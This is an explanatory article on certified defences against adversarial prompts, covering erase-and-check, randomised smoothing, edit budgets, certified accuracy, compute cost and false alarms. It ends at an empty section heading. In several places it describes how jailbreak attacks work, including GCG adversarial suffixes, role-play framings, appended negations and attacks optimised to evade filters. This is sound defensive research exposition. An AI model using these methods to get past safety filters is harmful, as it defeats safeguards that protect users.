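# Certified defences against adversarial prompts and what they cost to run

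## What a certificate for a prompt defence promises

A certified defence against adversarial prompts is a safeguard for a language model that comes with a mathematical proof that no alteration of a prompt within a stated limit can overturn a safety decision, usually the verdict that the prompt is harmful. Most safeguards have no such proof. Their developers attack them, count how often the attacks work, and fix what they can. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presented one of the earliest procedures with a guarantee. Like that procedure, most later ones require the defender to run a model on many altered copies of every prompt. The published experiments mostly used models from 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4o, so their results are dated, but the reasoning behind the proofs still applies.

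### Tokens, passes and filters

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. One run of the network over an input is a forward pass. The network processes all the prompt's tokens together in one pass, then needs another pass for each token it writes, so a 200-token answer takes 201 passes.

A safety filter is a model that labels a text harmful or safe. Developers often place one in front of the language model whose answers they want to keep safe, here called the protected model. The filter can be a small classifier trained for the job or a large language model instructed to reply "harmful" or "not harmful".

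An adversarial prompt is one that somebody has altered so that a filter or protected model makes a different decision than it would on the original. Suppose a filter correctly flags the text "Explain how to do [forbidden thing]". The attacker adds junk to the end, giving "Explain how to do [forbidden thing] lamp verso ;; tuple ninth", and keeps changing the junk until the filter labels the whole text safe. Any human reader can still see the request. The added junk is called an adversarial suffix. Zou and colleagues automated the search for these suffixes in 2023 with an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), and Kumar and colleagues report that a 20-token suffix could reduce GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful prompts to 16%.

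### The definition

Let D(x) be the decision that the whole defence reaches on a prompt x. Let B(x, d) be the set of all prompts that an attacker can make from x with at most d edits of an agreed kind. The kind of edit and the number d together form the edit budget. A certificate for x is a proof that

for every x′ in B(x, d): D(x′) = D(x).

The statement holds for every x′ in B(x, d), so it makes no difference how the attacker finds x′. It holds even against someone who has the filter's weights, unlimited computing time and an unpublished method.

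Defences against misuse often need only half of this, the guarantee that if the defence flags x as harmful, then D(x′) = "harmful" for every x′ in B(x, d). Kumar and colleagues certify only this half, arguing that a user has little reason to make a harmless question look harmful and have it refused. That seems right for a user typing into a chat window, but it is less convincing where a third party can insert text into someone else's prompt, for instance through a web page that the model reads, since that party may want the prompt to be refused.

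A filter that labels every text harmful also trivially satisfies the one-sided version for any budget. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a theoretical analysis of rules for model outputs, similarly observes that a guard can be sound, meaning it never lets a forbidden output through, and still block everything. A certificate therefore needs to be reported with the share of harmless prompts that the defence lets pass, which this literature measures in experiments without a proof.

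The one-sided certificate is a statement about x, but it also helps a defender who receives only x′. If x′ is at most d edits away from a request the defence is certified to flag, the defence flags x′ too. The defender does not need to recover x or know whether an attack took place.

### What the attacker may change

Kumar and colleagues define three types of attack that only add tokens. In a suffix attack, the attacker appends a block of at most d tokens to the prompt. In an insertion attack, the attacker can place one such block anywhere, including the front or the end. In an infusion attack, the attacker can scatter up to d tokens across any positions. All three keep every token of the original request in order.

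Under a substitution budget, the prompt's length stays fixed and the attacker may replace the tokens at up to d positions, including those that carry the request. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies against this kind of edit. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower case where the replacements are synonyms. Edit distance, the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn x into x′, is the widest of the common budgets. Any attack that fits one of the other budgets with d tokens is also within an edit distance of d.

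The table shows roughly how many prompts an attacker could produce from a 16-token request with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's. Sixteen tokens is the average length of the harmful requests in AdvBench, the benchmark used in most of these experiments.

| Edit budget | What the attacker may do | d = 2 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | Add one block at the end | 1.6 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^102 |
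| Insertion | Add one block anywhere | 2.8 × 10^11 | 2.4 × 10^103 |
| Infusion | Add tokens at any positions | 2.5 × 10^12 | 1.0 × 10^112 |
| Substitution | Replace tokens, length fixed | 2.0 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^81 (all 16 replaced) |
| Edit distance | Add, delete or replace | more than any row above | more than any row above |

The suffix figure is 128,000 to the power of 20. Insertion multiplies it by the 17 places where the block can go, and infusion by the roughly 7 billion ways of interleaving 20 new tokens with 16 old ones. Trying every attack is infeasible. A machine that had checked a billion billion suffixes per second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10^35 of them. Even two substitutions in one short sentence allow two trillion variants.

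So a proof has to cover the whole set without checking each member. Erasing tokens does this by ensuring that the original request is among the texts the filter checks. Smoothing replaces a single decision with the average or majority decision over randomly altered copies, and relies on the overlap between the copies of x and the copies of x′.

Some attacks, such as paraphrases, fit these definitions awkwardly. If the attacker swaps two words for synonyms and each word is one token, a substitution budget of 2 covers the change. A free rewording falls outside the suffix, insertion and infusion budgets because it does not preserve the original tokens, and outside the substitution budget if it changes the length. Its edit distance can be measured, but for a thoroughly reworded 16-token sentence it will be close to 16, whereas the substitution certificates that Chen and colleagues obtained for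 a GPT-4o detector averaged 2.02 tokens.

In practice, certificates do not cover a role-play framing ("you are an actor rehearsing a scene in which..."), even where the definition would formally admit it. The request often survives intact inside the framing, so the added text can be treated as an insertion. Text only in front of the request is one insertion, but text on both sides is two, which the basic insertion budget excludes, though Kumar and colleagues extend their procedure to several blocks. Infusion covers both arrangements if there are at most d added tokens. But a substantial framing runs to dozens of tokens, and the largest infusion budget for which Kumar and colleagues report results is six. Chen and colleagues expressly exclude long, natural-looking prompts from their guarantees.

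A certificate for suffixes of up to 20 tokens gives no information about a suffix of 21. The longer attack may still fail. With token erasure, for instance, the filter checks a version of the request with only one junk token left, and it may flag that version, but this isn't guaranteed. The certificate must also hold for every length up to its limit. Chen and colleagues give the example of a defence that always deletes the last two tokens, which is safe against suffixes of exactly two tokens but can be defeated by a suffix of one. The reported radius must therefore be the smallest over all suffix lengths.

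The most troublesome case is a suffix that changes what the prompt asks for. Chen and colleagues note that a dangerous request followed by "Do not answer this" can reasonably pass for benign, yet a certificate for suffixes of that length forces the verdict "harmful". They conclude that the certified radius against suffixes should not be too large. This limit follows from measuring attacks in tokens, since a few tokens can reverse a prompt's meaning and a complete rewording can preserve it. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) say that defining a tractable and meaningful notion of neighbourhood among token sequences is an open problem.

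### Certified radius and certified accuracy

One way papers report the strength of a certificate is by its certified radius, the largest d for which the certificate holds on a given prompt. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) uses the same definition and gives its defence a third verdict, "abstain", beside "safe" and "harmful". Radii are comparable only when they use the same unit. For the GPT-4o detector, Chen and colleagues found an average radius of 2.02 for token substitutions and 3.84 for character substitutions, but the larger figure is not evidence of a stronger defence.

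Certified accuracy is the share of test prompts that receive the correct verdict and a certificate for a given budget. Kumar and colleagues proved that their erasure procedure is at least as accurate on attacked harmful prompts as its inner filter is on the same prompts without an attack. They therefore only had to run the filter on clean harmful prompts to find the certified accuracy. It was 92% on 520 AdvBench requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 held-out requests from the same benchmark with DistilBERT, a much smaller network that they had trained for the task.

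These figures do not depend on d, so they do not measure how much editing the defence withstands. A larger d requires more passes and causes more false alarms on harmless prompts. A certificate extends the filter's correct verdict on a prompt to edited versions of that prompt, so it adds nothing where the filter misses the plain request. For a filter without randomness, a certified accuracy of 92% would mean that no edit within the budget helps the attacker on 92 prompts in 100, and that the attacker may not need an edit on the other eight. The DistilBERT filter's perfect score is based on requests much like the ones it was trained on, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of harmful requests.

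### Guarantees that resemble certificates

A high measured detection rate is the result most often mistaken for a certificate. Chen and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, which rejects prompts whose wording is statistically improbable, in front of Llama-3-8B on 50 AdvBench requests. They attacked it with I²-GCG, their strengthened version of GCG. The defended system refused every request when they optimised the attack suffixes against the undefended model, but none when they optimised them against the complete system, including the filter. A measured rate is only an upper bound on worst-case robustness, because a better attack can lower it, whereas a certificate gives a lower bound.

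Measured refusal rates are even harder to interpret when the defence is randomised. With random token masking added, three models refused between 80% and 88% of requests under the same strong attack. Chen and colleagues do not believe these numbers reflect the worst case. Masking disrupts the search for a suffix, but a handwritten sentence asking the model not to answer was enough to make their masked detector label a dangerous request safe. More generally, Kezins and colleagues note that red-teaming, the practice of testing a system by attacking it, can show that the attempted attacks failed but cannot rule out other attacks that would succeed.

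A failure rate over a distribution of prompts, even a proven one, does not guarantee protection against an attacker. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) offers certification against random prompt perturbations, such as different wordings of the same question. One part of *Beyond Red-Teaming* gives probabilistic certificates by fitting a statistical model to a classifier's internal representations of harmful texts and computing the probability that a draw from that model lands on the correct side of the threshold. Such results are useful for ordinary traffic, but an attacker can search for a failure that would occur only once in a million random draws.

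Certificates from smoothing also carry a probability, commonly 99% confidence, but this one is less of a concern. It accounts for the chance that the defender's random sampling overstates how well the detector performs on altered copies. If the estimate is accurate, the guarantee still covers every edit within the budget.

Other theorems hold only for attacks with an assumed property. SmoothLLM randomly perturbs characters of the prompt and takes a majority vote over the resulting answers. Its guarantee in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) assumes that the adversarial suffix is k-unstable, meaning that it stops working once at least k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the assumption to a probabilistic one and calls SmoothLLM the first formal certificate for jailbreak robustness. By the definition above, the result is conditional,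 because the mathematics is sound but whether a new attacker's suffix satisfies the assumption is an empirical question.

### Three things one can certify

So far, the decision D has been a verdict on a prompt. Chen and colleagues distinguish three things that a smoothing proof could be about. In each case, the defender averages a score between 0 and 1 over randomly altered copies of the prompt, and the proof must show that this average stays above a threshold τ for every edit within the budget.

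The score can be a detector's output, near 1 for harmful prompts and near 0 for safe ones, or the probability that the protected model does not begin its answer with "sure". Many attacks are optimised to produce that first word, so ruling it out would stop them. For this score, τ has to be 1 − 1/|V|, where |V| is the vocabulary size. The most likely first token always has a probability of at least 1/|V|, so a word below that level cannot be the most likely. This guarantee does not cover attacks optimised for a different opening. The most ambitious choice is to let the protected model write its whole answer to each copy and have a judge score the answer 1 if it is safe and 0 if not. The certificate would then guarantee that the output is safe with probability at least τ.

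That last version is the one a user would want, but nobody has it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* proves that a perfect guard is impossible when the generator is unrestricted and the output policy is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. That theorem doesn't explain why deployed models lack such a guard, because their output length is limited and, under the same analysis, a fixed limit allows an exact guard in principle.

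Suppose the defence hides each token with probability 0.25 and the attacker may substitute two tokens. Even if every altered copy of the original prompt received a perfect score, the proof could guarantee an average score of only 0.25², or about 0.06, on the edited prompt. A guarantee that whole outputs are safe with probability at least 0.06 is worthless. The first-word certificate requires a level of 0.99999 for a vocabulary of 128,000.

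A value of 0.06 is enough for a detector, because the defender can set the threshold very low and flag a prompt when even a tiny share of its copies looks harmful. Chen and colleagues set τ at 4.6 × 10^-5, or about one copy in 22,000, which is far below 0.06. They chose this threshold by calibrating on benign prompts and saw no false alarms, though they note that this does not establish a false-alarm rate of zero in general. Their published certificates therefore concern detectors, and *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* likewise certifies a filter's verdict. This makes the guarantee narrower. A certified verdict of "harmful" keeps the prompt away from the protected model, but if the filter passes a prompt, the certificate does not cover what the model then writes.

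### Where the repeated passes run

The choice of object also determines which network must run repeatedly, which makes a large difference to the computation required. The computation in a pass is roughly proportional to the size of the network multiplied by the number of tokens it processes. An illustrative example, in round numbers, has a prompt of 36 tokens (a 16-token request plus a 20-token suffix), an answer of 200 tokens, ten altered copies, and a filter one-hundredth the size of the protected model.

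With no defence, the protected model processes 236 tokens to answer the prompt once. Sending the ten copies through the filter adds 360 tokens, each needing a hundredth of the computation of a token in the protected model. That is equivalent to 3.6 more tokens, so the defence increases computation by about 1.5%. If the protected model has to answer all ten copies in full, it processes 2,360 tokens, ten times as many as with no defence. Running the copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

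SmoothLLM uses the arrangement that takes more compute, since it votes over the protected model's own responses. Token erasure and the detector certificates of Chen and colleagues use a filter instead. A filter can still be a large network. The Llama 2 filter in the erasure experiments is a full language model that generates its label as text, so each check takes several passes, while DistilBERT returns a score after one. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o and Llama models as detectors, and in their main experiments a diffusion language model repaired each altered copy before the detector checked it. This setup runs two networks on every copy, and the detector may be as large as the model it protects.

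## Erasing tokens and checking every remainder

Kumar and colleagues call their procedure erase-and-check. It works against attacks that only add tokens, because deleting exactly the added tokens recovers the original request. The defender doesn't know which tokens were added, so the procedure deletes every candidate set in turn and runs a safety filter on what remains. It labels the prompt harmful if the filter flags the full prompt or any remainder, and safe otherwise.

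### The procedure and its proof

For suffix attacks with a budget of d tokens, the steps are:

1. Run the filter on the prompt as received. If the filter flags it, stop and return "harmful".
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on the remainder. If the filter flags it, stop and return "harmful".
3. Repeat with the last two tokens erased, then three, and so on up to d.
4. If the filter has flagged nothing, return "safe".

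The earlier example, "Explain how to do [forbidden thing] lamp verso ;; tuple ninth", ends in five tokens of junk if we count each word of junk as one token. The full text fools the filter. With one token erased, the remainder still ends in "lamp verso ;; tuple" and may fool it too. With five erased, only the plain request remains. If the filter flags that request, the defence returns "harmful", whatever the filter does with the other remainders. Further erasures cut into the request itself. They don't help with this prompt, but the defender makes them because it can't tell where the junk begins.

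The proof follows the same path. Write P for the original harmful prompt, α for the suffix and |α| for its length. Let h(x) be 1 if the filter flags x and 0 if not, and let EC(x) be the verdict of the whole procedure in the same notation. EC(P + α) is the largest value of h over the received prompt and its d remainders. If |α| ≤ d, one of those texts is P, so

EC(P + α) ≥ h(P).

A filter can also be random, as a language model is when it samples its replies. The same argument then gives an inequality between probabilities: erase-and-check flags P + α at least as often as the filter flags P. Averaging over a set H of harmful prompts produces the theorem that Kumar and colleagues state:

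E[EC(P + α)] ≥ E[h(P)], for P drawn from H and every α with |α| ≤ d.

The inequality holds for each prompt separately, so it still holds if the attacker tailors a different suffix to each one. The theorem holds regardless of how the filter works or how it behaves on nonsensical text.

With a random filter, though, an average detection rate of 92% is a weaker guarantee than it looks, because it doesn't show whether an attacker gains by resubmitting a prompt. If the filter misses every harmful prompt 8% of the time by chance, the theorem can't rule out a chance as high as 57% that a prompt submitted ten times gets through at least once. If the filter always misses the same 8% of prompts, resubmitting gains nothing.

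For insertion attacks, the procedure erases each contiguous block of up to d tokens in turn. For infusion attacks, it erases each set of up to d tokens, contiguous or not. For both attacks, one of the erased sets is exactly what the attacker added, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

Erase-and-check can certify longer suffixes because a single flagged remainder is enough to label a prompt harmful. Kumar and colleagues compared this rule with a majority vote over the same texts. With a suffix of |α| tokens, |α| of the texts in the vote still contain part of the suffix, and in the worst case the filter passes all of them. They proved that the vote can certify suffixes of at most min(s − 1, ⌊d/2⌋) tokens, where s is the number of texts the filter flags when it checks the clean prompt in the same way. With d = 20, a vote can certify at most ten tokens, while erase-and-check can certify twenty.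 The vote often certifies fewer than ten, because a harmful request with its end cut off may no longer look harmful, which makes s small.

Erasing tokens cannot recover the request P if the attacker replaces or deletes one of its words, and Kumar and colleagues leave such edits to future work. Part of the argument could still apply to replacements, since erasing the replaced tokens leaves P with gaps. If a defender had verified that the filter flags P with any d tokens missing, they would have a certificate against d substitutions, but this is a much harder task for the filter than recognising complete requests. The theorem also gives no guarantee when no remainder is a recognisably harmful prompt, which can happen with fluent jailbreaks like those in *Breaking the Assumptions* by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026).

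The guarantee has a smaller gap at the boundary between request and junk. The proof treats the received prompt as the tokens of P followed by the tokens of α. A real system receives text and then splits it into tokens, so letters typed directly after the last word of the request can share a token with part of that word. Erasing whole tokens then can't recover the exact request. A filter would probably flag a version with a few letters missing or left over, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

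### One check offline, many checks per request

The two sides of the inequality take very different amounts of computation. The right-hand side, the certified accuracy, takes one check per test prompt, because the defender knows P in this test and needs no search.

A deployed system receives P + α without knowing where P ends or whether there is an α. The guarantee depends on P being among the texts the filter checks, so the system has to run the filter on every possible original. If the defender knew that the suffix had five tokens, one check on the text left after erasing them would be enough. Always erasing the full 20 tokens wouldn't work, because many harmful requests are shorter than that and could be erased entirely.

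The procedure can stop at the first flagged text, so a harmful prompt often needs fewer checks than the full count. A harmful request that the filter recognises, followed by a five-token suffix, needs at most six. A safe prompt goes through every check unless the filter flags something by mistake, and safe prompts make up most of the traffic on an ordinary service.

### Counting the checks

Let n be the number of tokens in the received prompt, including anything the attacker added. If n is at least d, suffix mode runs d + 1 checks, one on the full prompt and one on each of d remainders.

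In insertion mode, a block of j tokens can start at n − j + 1 positions. Adding these up for every j from 1 to d, and adding one check for the prompt itself, gives

1 + nd − d(d − 1)/2, for d ≤ n.

For n = 50 and d = 20, that is 1 + 1,000 − 190 = 811.

In infusion mode, the procedure checks one remainder for every set of at most d positions, so the count is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of n. For n = 50 and d = 6, the terms are 1, 50, 1,225, 19,600, 230,300, 2,118,760 and 15,890,700, and they add up to 18,260,636. A filter that handled a thousand texts a second would need about five hours for one prompt.

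| Edit budget | 14-token prompt | 50-token prompt | 1,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix, d = 20 | 15 | 21 | 21 |
| Insertion, d = 20 | 106 | 811 | 19,811 |
| Infusion, d = 6 | 6,476 | 18,260,636 | 1.4 × 10^15 |

In the first column, the suffix and insertion budgets exceed the length of the prompt, so the counts stop growing once they include the empty text. The safe prompts in the experiments average roughly fourteen tokens. The last column is closer to the length of a prompt that includes a pasted document.

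Suffix mode is the only one in which the number of remainders to check doesn't depend on the prompt's length. With a fixed budget, the number grows in proportion to length for insertion, and roughly as the sixth power of length for infusion with six tokens. The suffix remainders are also all beginnings of the same text, so some filters can share most of the computation between them.

Allowing several inserted blocks also greatly increases the number of checks. Kumar and colleagues report that it grows as (nd)^k for k blocks of up to d tokens each in an n-token prompt. For a 50-token prompt with blocks of up to six tokens, one block requires 286 checks and two require 34,696, even after removing duplicates that occur when the two blocks touch. A defender would want to allow two blocks against a framing that puts text on both sides of a request, and six tokens per side is very short for such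 a framing.

### What the experiments measured

Kumar and colleagues instructed their Llama 2 filter to answer "not harmful" when a request was unclear, or too short and incomplete. The program flagged a prompt unless the filter's reply contained a phrase such as "not harmful". They trained the DistilBERT filter on 400 harmful and 400 safe prompts, holding back 120 of each for testing. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench. They got the safe ones by asking ChatGPT for useful prompts, and it produced questions such as "How does solar energy work and what are its advantages and disadvantages?"

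They added erased versions of the safe prompts to DistilBERT's training data, labelled safe, so that the filter would learn to pass fragments of harmless questions. They didn't add erased versions of the harmful prompts, because a fragment of a harmful request may not be harmful. The theorem only requires the filter to recognise complete harmful requests, so the filter can pass any other fragment without weakening the guarantee.

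The certified accuracy was 92% for Llama 2 on 520 prompts and 100% for DistilBERT on 120. For Llama 2, Kumar and colleagues averaged over 60,000 draws from the 520 prompts to even out the randomness in its replies. The documentation of their code, *certified llm safety*, lists 99% for DistilBERT, a difference of about one prompt out of 120. The DistilBERT test set is too small to distinguish a perfect filter from one that misses 2% of similar requests, since the latter would still catch all 120 about 9% of the time.

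In the February 2024 revision of their paper, Kumar and colleagues report that in suffix mode, with up to 20 tokens erased, the Llama 2 version labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly and the DistilBERT version 98%. They gave 94% for Llama 2 in an earlier version of the paper.

The researchers also measured running time on safe prompts, using a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. With Llama 2 as the filter, suffix mode took at most 1.5 seconds per prompt for budgets of up to 30 tokens. This was partly because Llama 2 often responded to cut-off prompts with requests for clarification, which made its replies longer and slower to generate. The researchers had to shrink the experiments for the larger budgets. In an early round with Llama 2, they cut the insertion test to 100 prompts and 12 erased tokens, and the infusion test to 30 prompts and three erased tokens.

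DistilBERT was up to 40 times faster in insertion mode, which allowed Kumar and colleagues to raise the budget to 30 tokens at less than half a second per prompt. The time hardly rises at the upper end of this range, but only because the test prompts are short. For a prompt of n tokens, raising the budget from d − 1 to d adds n − d + 1 checks, one for each position where a block of d tokens fits. On a 14-token prompt, the first step adds 14 checks, the tenth adds five and the fourteenth adds one. Blocks longer than 14 tokens don't fit, so budgets of 14 and 30 require the same number of checks. The time for an attacked prompt would level off later, because a 30-token insertion makes a 14-token request 44 tokens long. The procedure would then check up to 886 texts, compared with 106 for the clean prompt, although it would stop as soon as the filter flagged one.

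In infusion mode, by contrast, Kumar and colleagues found in the early round with Llama 2 that the average time per prompt increased significantly with the budget, even though they erased at most three tokens. With a budget of six, a 14-token prompt requires 6,476 checks, while a 30-token prompt, the length of the longest safe prompt in the data, requires 768,212. That is more than a hundred times as many checks for about twice the length, so a few longer prompts would greatly raise the average time.

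Newer hardware or a faster filter would reduce all these times but not the number of checks. Even a machine a thousand times faster would help very little in infusion mode, because going from six erased tokens to nine multiplies the number of checks for a 50-token prompt by about 170.

### How false alarms accumulate

The rule that makes the theorem work, that one flagged text is enough, also gives the filter many chances to be wrong about a harmless prompt. Suppose it wrongly flags a safe text with probability e, independently at each of N checks. The chance of at least one false alarm is

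1 − (1 − e)^N.

With e = 0.1%, a single check refuses one harmless prompt in a thousand. The rate rises to about 2% with 21 checks and about 56% with 811, and a refusal is practically certain with 18 million. Under the same assumption, keeping false alarms at 1% would require a filter that errs about once in 80,000 checks for the insertion budget and about once in two billion for the infusion budget.

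The measured false-alarm rates for suffix mode, 3% with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT, are close to the calculated 2%. This agreement is partly luck, since the 0.1% error per check is only an illustration. The safe prompts averaged about 15 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, so a budget of 20 produced around 16 checks. If those checks were independent, a 3% false-alarm rate would correspond to an error of about 0.2% per check.

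In insertion mode, the measured false alarm rate is much further from the calculated one. With DistilBERT and up to 30 erased tokens, Kumar and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of safe prompts were falsely flagged, compared with the calculated 56%. Prompt length again explains much of the difference. A 14-token prompt needs 106 checks, for which the formula gives 10%.

The rest has to come from the filter and from the similarity between remainders. Removing "and" from "Describe the folklore and traditions associated with Halloween" barely changes the text, and a filter that passes one version will usually pass the other. Its errors therefore cluster on a few prompts, where several remainders may trigger it at once, and most prompts raise no false alarm. If all the checks on a prompt always agreed, 811 checks would raise no more false alarms than one. Training on safe prompts with tokens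 erased also reduces false alarms by lowering the error on fragments, where an ordinary classifier would be least reliable. For Llama 2, the instruction to pass short and incomplete requests has a similar purpose.

This is a weak test, however. With one false alarm in 120 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%. The safe prompts are also general-knowledge questions about topics such as Marie Curie or Halloween, which a filter is unlikely to mistake for dangerous requests. Questions about medication doses or computer security would be a harder test, as would long prompts that mention violence in passing.

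Even a perfect filter would leave some false alarms. Erasing "not" from the harmless request "Tell me how not to hurt people" leaves "Tell me how to hurt people", which a good filter should flag. The certificate requires this outcome, since an attacker allowed to insert one token could have started from the second sentence and added "not". Kumar and colleagues rely on the observation that, in everyday use, pieces of safe prompts are usually safe. That is plausible for suffix mode, where the pieces are just unfinished sentences. It is less plausible when the budget lets the procedure delete negations from the middle of a sentence. In infusion mode, where the procedure can pick out any words, a long harmless text may well contain a harmful one.

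### Checking fewer remainders

Kumar and colleagues also propose three faster variants, which they call empirical defences because none has a certificate. They tested these variants against suffixes generated with GCG, which they adapted to make DistilBERT label harmful prompts as safe. When the suffix was 20 tokens long, DistilBERT on its own labelled every harmful test prompt as safe.

RandEC checks the received prompt and a random sample of the remainders. Kumar and colleagues report that sampling 30% of the remainders detected over 90% of the attacked prompts and took 0.03 seconds per prompt. For a suffix budget of 20, RandEC checks the prompt and six remainders, which is seven checks instead of the full procedure's 21. It can't raise more false alarms than the full procedure because it checks a subset of the same texts.

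RandEC loses the certificate because its random sample may not include the remainder equal to P. At a sampling rate of 30%, P is checked only 30% of the time. The measured detection rate was three times as high, which shows that the filter also flagged other remainders, such as the request with a few tokens of junk still attached. GCG had optimised only the whole suffix, but an attacker who knew about RandEC could optimise shortened versions to evade the filter too. In the worst case, detection would fall to 30%, and an attacker who submitted the prompt three times would have a 97% chance of getting through at least once. Only a sampling rate of 100% restores the certificate, and at that rate RandEC is the same as erase-and-check.

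**GreedyEC** tries to find the adversarial tokens by erasing one token per round. In each round, it tests removing each token in turn, then permanently erases the one whose removal most increases the filter's score for "harmful". It needs a filter that returns a numerical score, as DistilBERT does. Nine rounds brought detection above 90% and took 0.06 seconds per prompt.

GreedyEC loses the certificate because it commits in each round to the erasure that raises the score most. The erased token may belong to the request, in which case no later round can reach P. Nine rounds also erase only nine tokens, so GreedyEC cannot recover P when the suffix has 20 tokens, even if every choice is right. Its successes at that length depend on the filter detecting a request with at least 11 junk tokens still attached.

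**GradEC** replaces the search with gradient-based optimisation. Erase-and-check looks for a set of erasures that leaves text the filter flags. Each set can be written as a mask, a list with a 1 for each token kept and a 0 for each token erased. GradEC lets the entries take any value between 0 and 1 and multiplies each token's embedding, the vector that represents it in the network, by its entry. The filter's output then changes smoothly with the mask, so GradEC can compute which changes would make the text look more harmful. A penalty discourages unnecessary erasures, and a falling "temperature" pushes the entries towards 0 or 1. After each step, GradEC rounds the mask, turns the remaining tokens back into text and runs the filter on it. Kumar and colleagues report over 90% detection after six steps and over 98% accuracy on safe prompts, in less than 0.05 seconds.

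GradEC loses the certificate because it replaces the exhaustive search with a few optimisation steps. The mask that recovers P is still among the possibilities, but the optimiser may not reach it before the steps run out. It can stop at a partly erased text that the filter passes, or move towards the right mask and round to a different one. An attacker could also look for junk tokens that make the gradients misleading.

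How much computation these variants save depends on how many checks they replace. For a 16-token request with a 20-token suffix, nine rounds of GreedyEC run the filter on 288 shortened texts, while erase-and-check in suffix mode needs 21 checks and provides a certificate. Each of GradEC's six steps involves a forward pass, a backward pass to compute the gradient and a check on the rounded text, so the six steps take about as many passes as the certified procedure. The two variants become worthwhile when the added tokens could be anywhere in the prompt, because they can erase tokens from any position. On the same 36-token prompt, full infusion mode with a budget of six would take up to 2.4 million checks and still couldn't certify against 20 added tokens.

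The detection rates for all three variants come from suffixes optimised against the bare filter. As with the perplexity filter that Chen and colleagues tested, these rates should not count as estimates of how the variants would perform against an attacker who knew about them.

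## Voting over altered copies of the prompt

Unlike erase-and-check, smoothing can certify against an attacker who replaces words in the request. The defence randomly alters many copies of the incoming prompt, runs the filter on each copy, and takes a vote of the verdicts. If two prompts differ in only a few places, the random changes will sometimes erase every difference between them, leaving a copy that could have come from either prompt. The proof uses this overlap to bound how far an attacker can move the vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established the standard form of the argument for images in 2019.

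### The smoothed decision

Let f(z) be the filter's score for a text z, 1 for harmful and 0 for safe, and let p(z|x) be the probability that random damage turns the prompt x into the copy z. The smoothed decision is the average score over all possible copies:

g(x) = Σ p(z|x) f(z), summed over every z.

The defence flags x when g(x) is at least a threshold τ, which is a majority vote when τ = 0.5. The clean score, p_A, is the value of g on an unattacked harmful prompt. A defender can only estimate p_A from a sample of copies, but a cautious underestimate is safe to use because Chen and colleagues prove that a lower p_A never gives a stronger certificate.

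For images, the defence adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. An attacker who moves the image by a distance d can then lower g to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the clean score p_A is 0.99, a majority vote certifies every change up to a distance of 2.33σ. Words have no comparable scale, since no token lies a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Text defences therefore hide, replace or delete whole tokens.

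Random masking, the simplest case, replaces each token independently with a blank symbol with probability β. If an attacker replaces d tokens of x to make x′, masking hides all d of those positions with probability β^d. The copy then contains only tokens that x and x′ share, so both prompts are equally likely to produce it. Every other copy shows at least one position where the prompts differ, and in the worst case the filter flags none of those made from x′.

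Write p_A = A + B, where A is the contribution from copies that hide all d positions and B is the contribution from the rest. The second group has a total probability of 1 − β^d and no score exceeds 1, so B is at most 1 − β^d. The attacked prompt keeps at least A. Therefore

g(x′) ≥ p_A − (1 − β^d).

With β = 0.9, three edits and a clean score of 0.95, the bound is 0.95 − 0.271 = 0.679, so a majority vote still flags the prompt.

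### The worst filter with the same clean score

Chen and colleagues derive this bound from a more general argument that works for any kind of random damage. They assume the defender knows only the filter's clean score, p_A, and look for whichever filter with that score would do worst on x′.

A filter is defined by which copies it flags. Each copy z has a weight, p(z|x), and a probability under x′, p(z|x′). The weights of the flagged copies must add up to p_A, and the lowest value g(x′) can take is the smallest possible sum of their probabilities under x′. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of fixed capacity while keeping a second total as small as possible. If the filter can also give scores between 0 and 1, the solution is to sort the copies by p(z|x′)/p(z|x) and flag them from the lowest ratio up until their weights add up to p_A.

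Masked copies of x fall into two groups. Those that reveal an edited position have total probability 1 − β^d under x and zero under x′, because x′ can't produce them. Every other copy is equally likely under both prompts. The worst filter returns A on all of the first group and on only enough of the second to reach p_A under x. Its probability of returning A under x′ is therefore p_A − (1 − β^d), which is the bound derived above.

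Chen and colleagues call the result "black-box tight" because the greedy procedure constructs a function that has the clean score p_A and falls exactly to the bound on x′, so no proof that uses p_A alone can give a higher bound. As a filter, this function would flag copies that still show a word the attacker is going to replace before flagging any others. A trained filter is unlikely to behave like that, so its real score on x′ is probably well above the bound. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring the filter on several reference prompts, since each extra measurement would rule out some of these functions. The sorting shortcut may then stop working. They also show that the bound can rise if the filter returns only 0 or 1, though the exact calculation can take exponential time and their published radii don't use it.

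The same method handles a second kind of damage, which swaps each token for a random one from the vocabulary with probability β. Any text can then arise from either prompt, so every copy the worst filter flags adds to its score on both. For the same p_A and any practical β, the certificate is at least as strong as with masking, but the advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows. In theory, a clean score of exactly 1 would certify against unlimited edits, but only a filter that flags every possible text could have that score.

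### What the filter can still read

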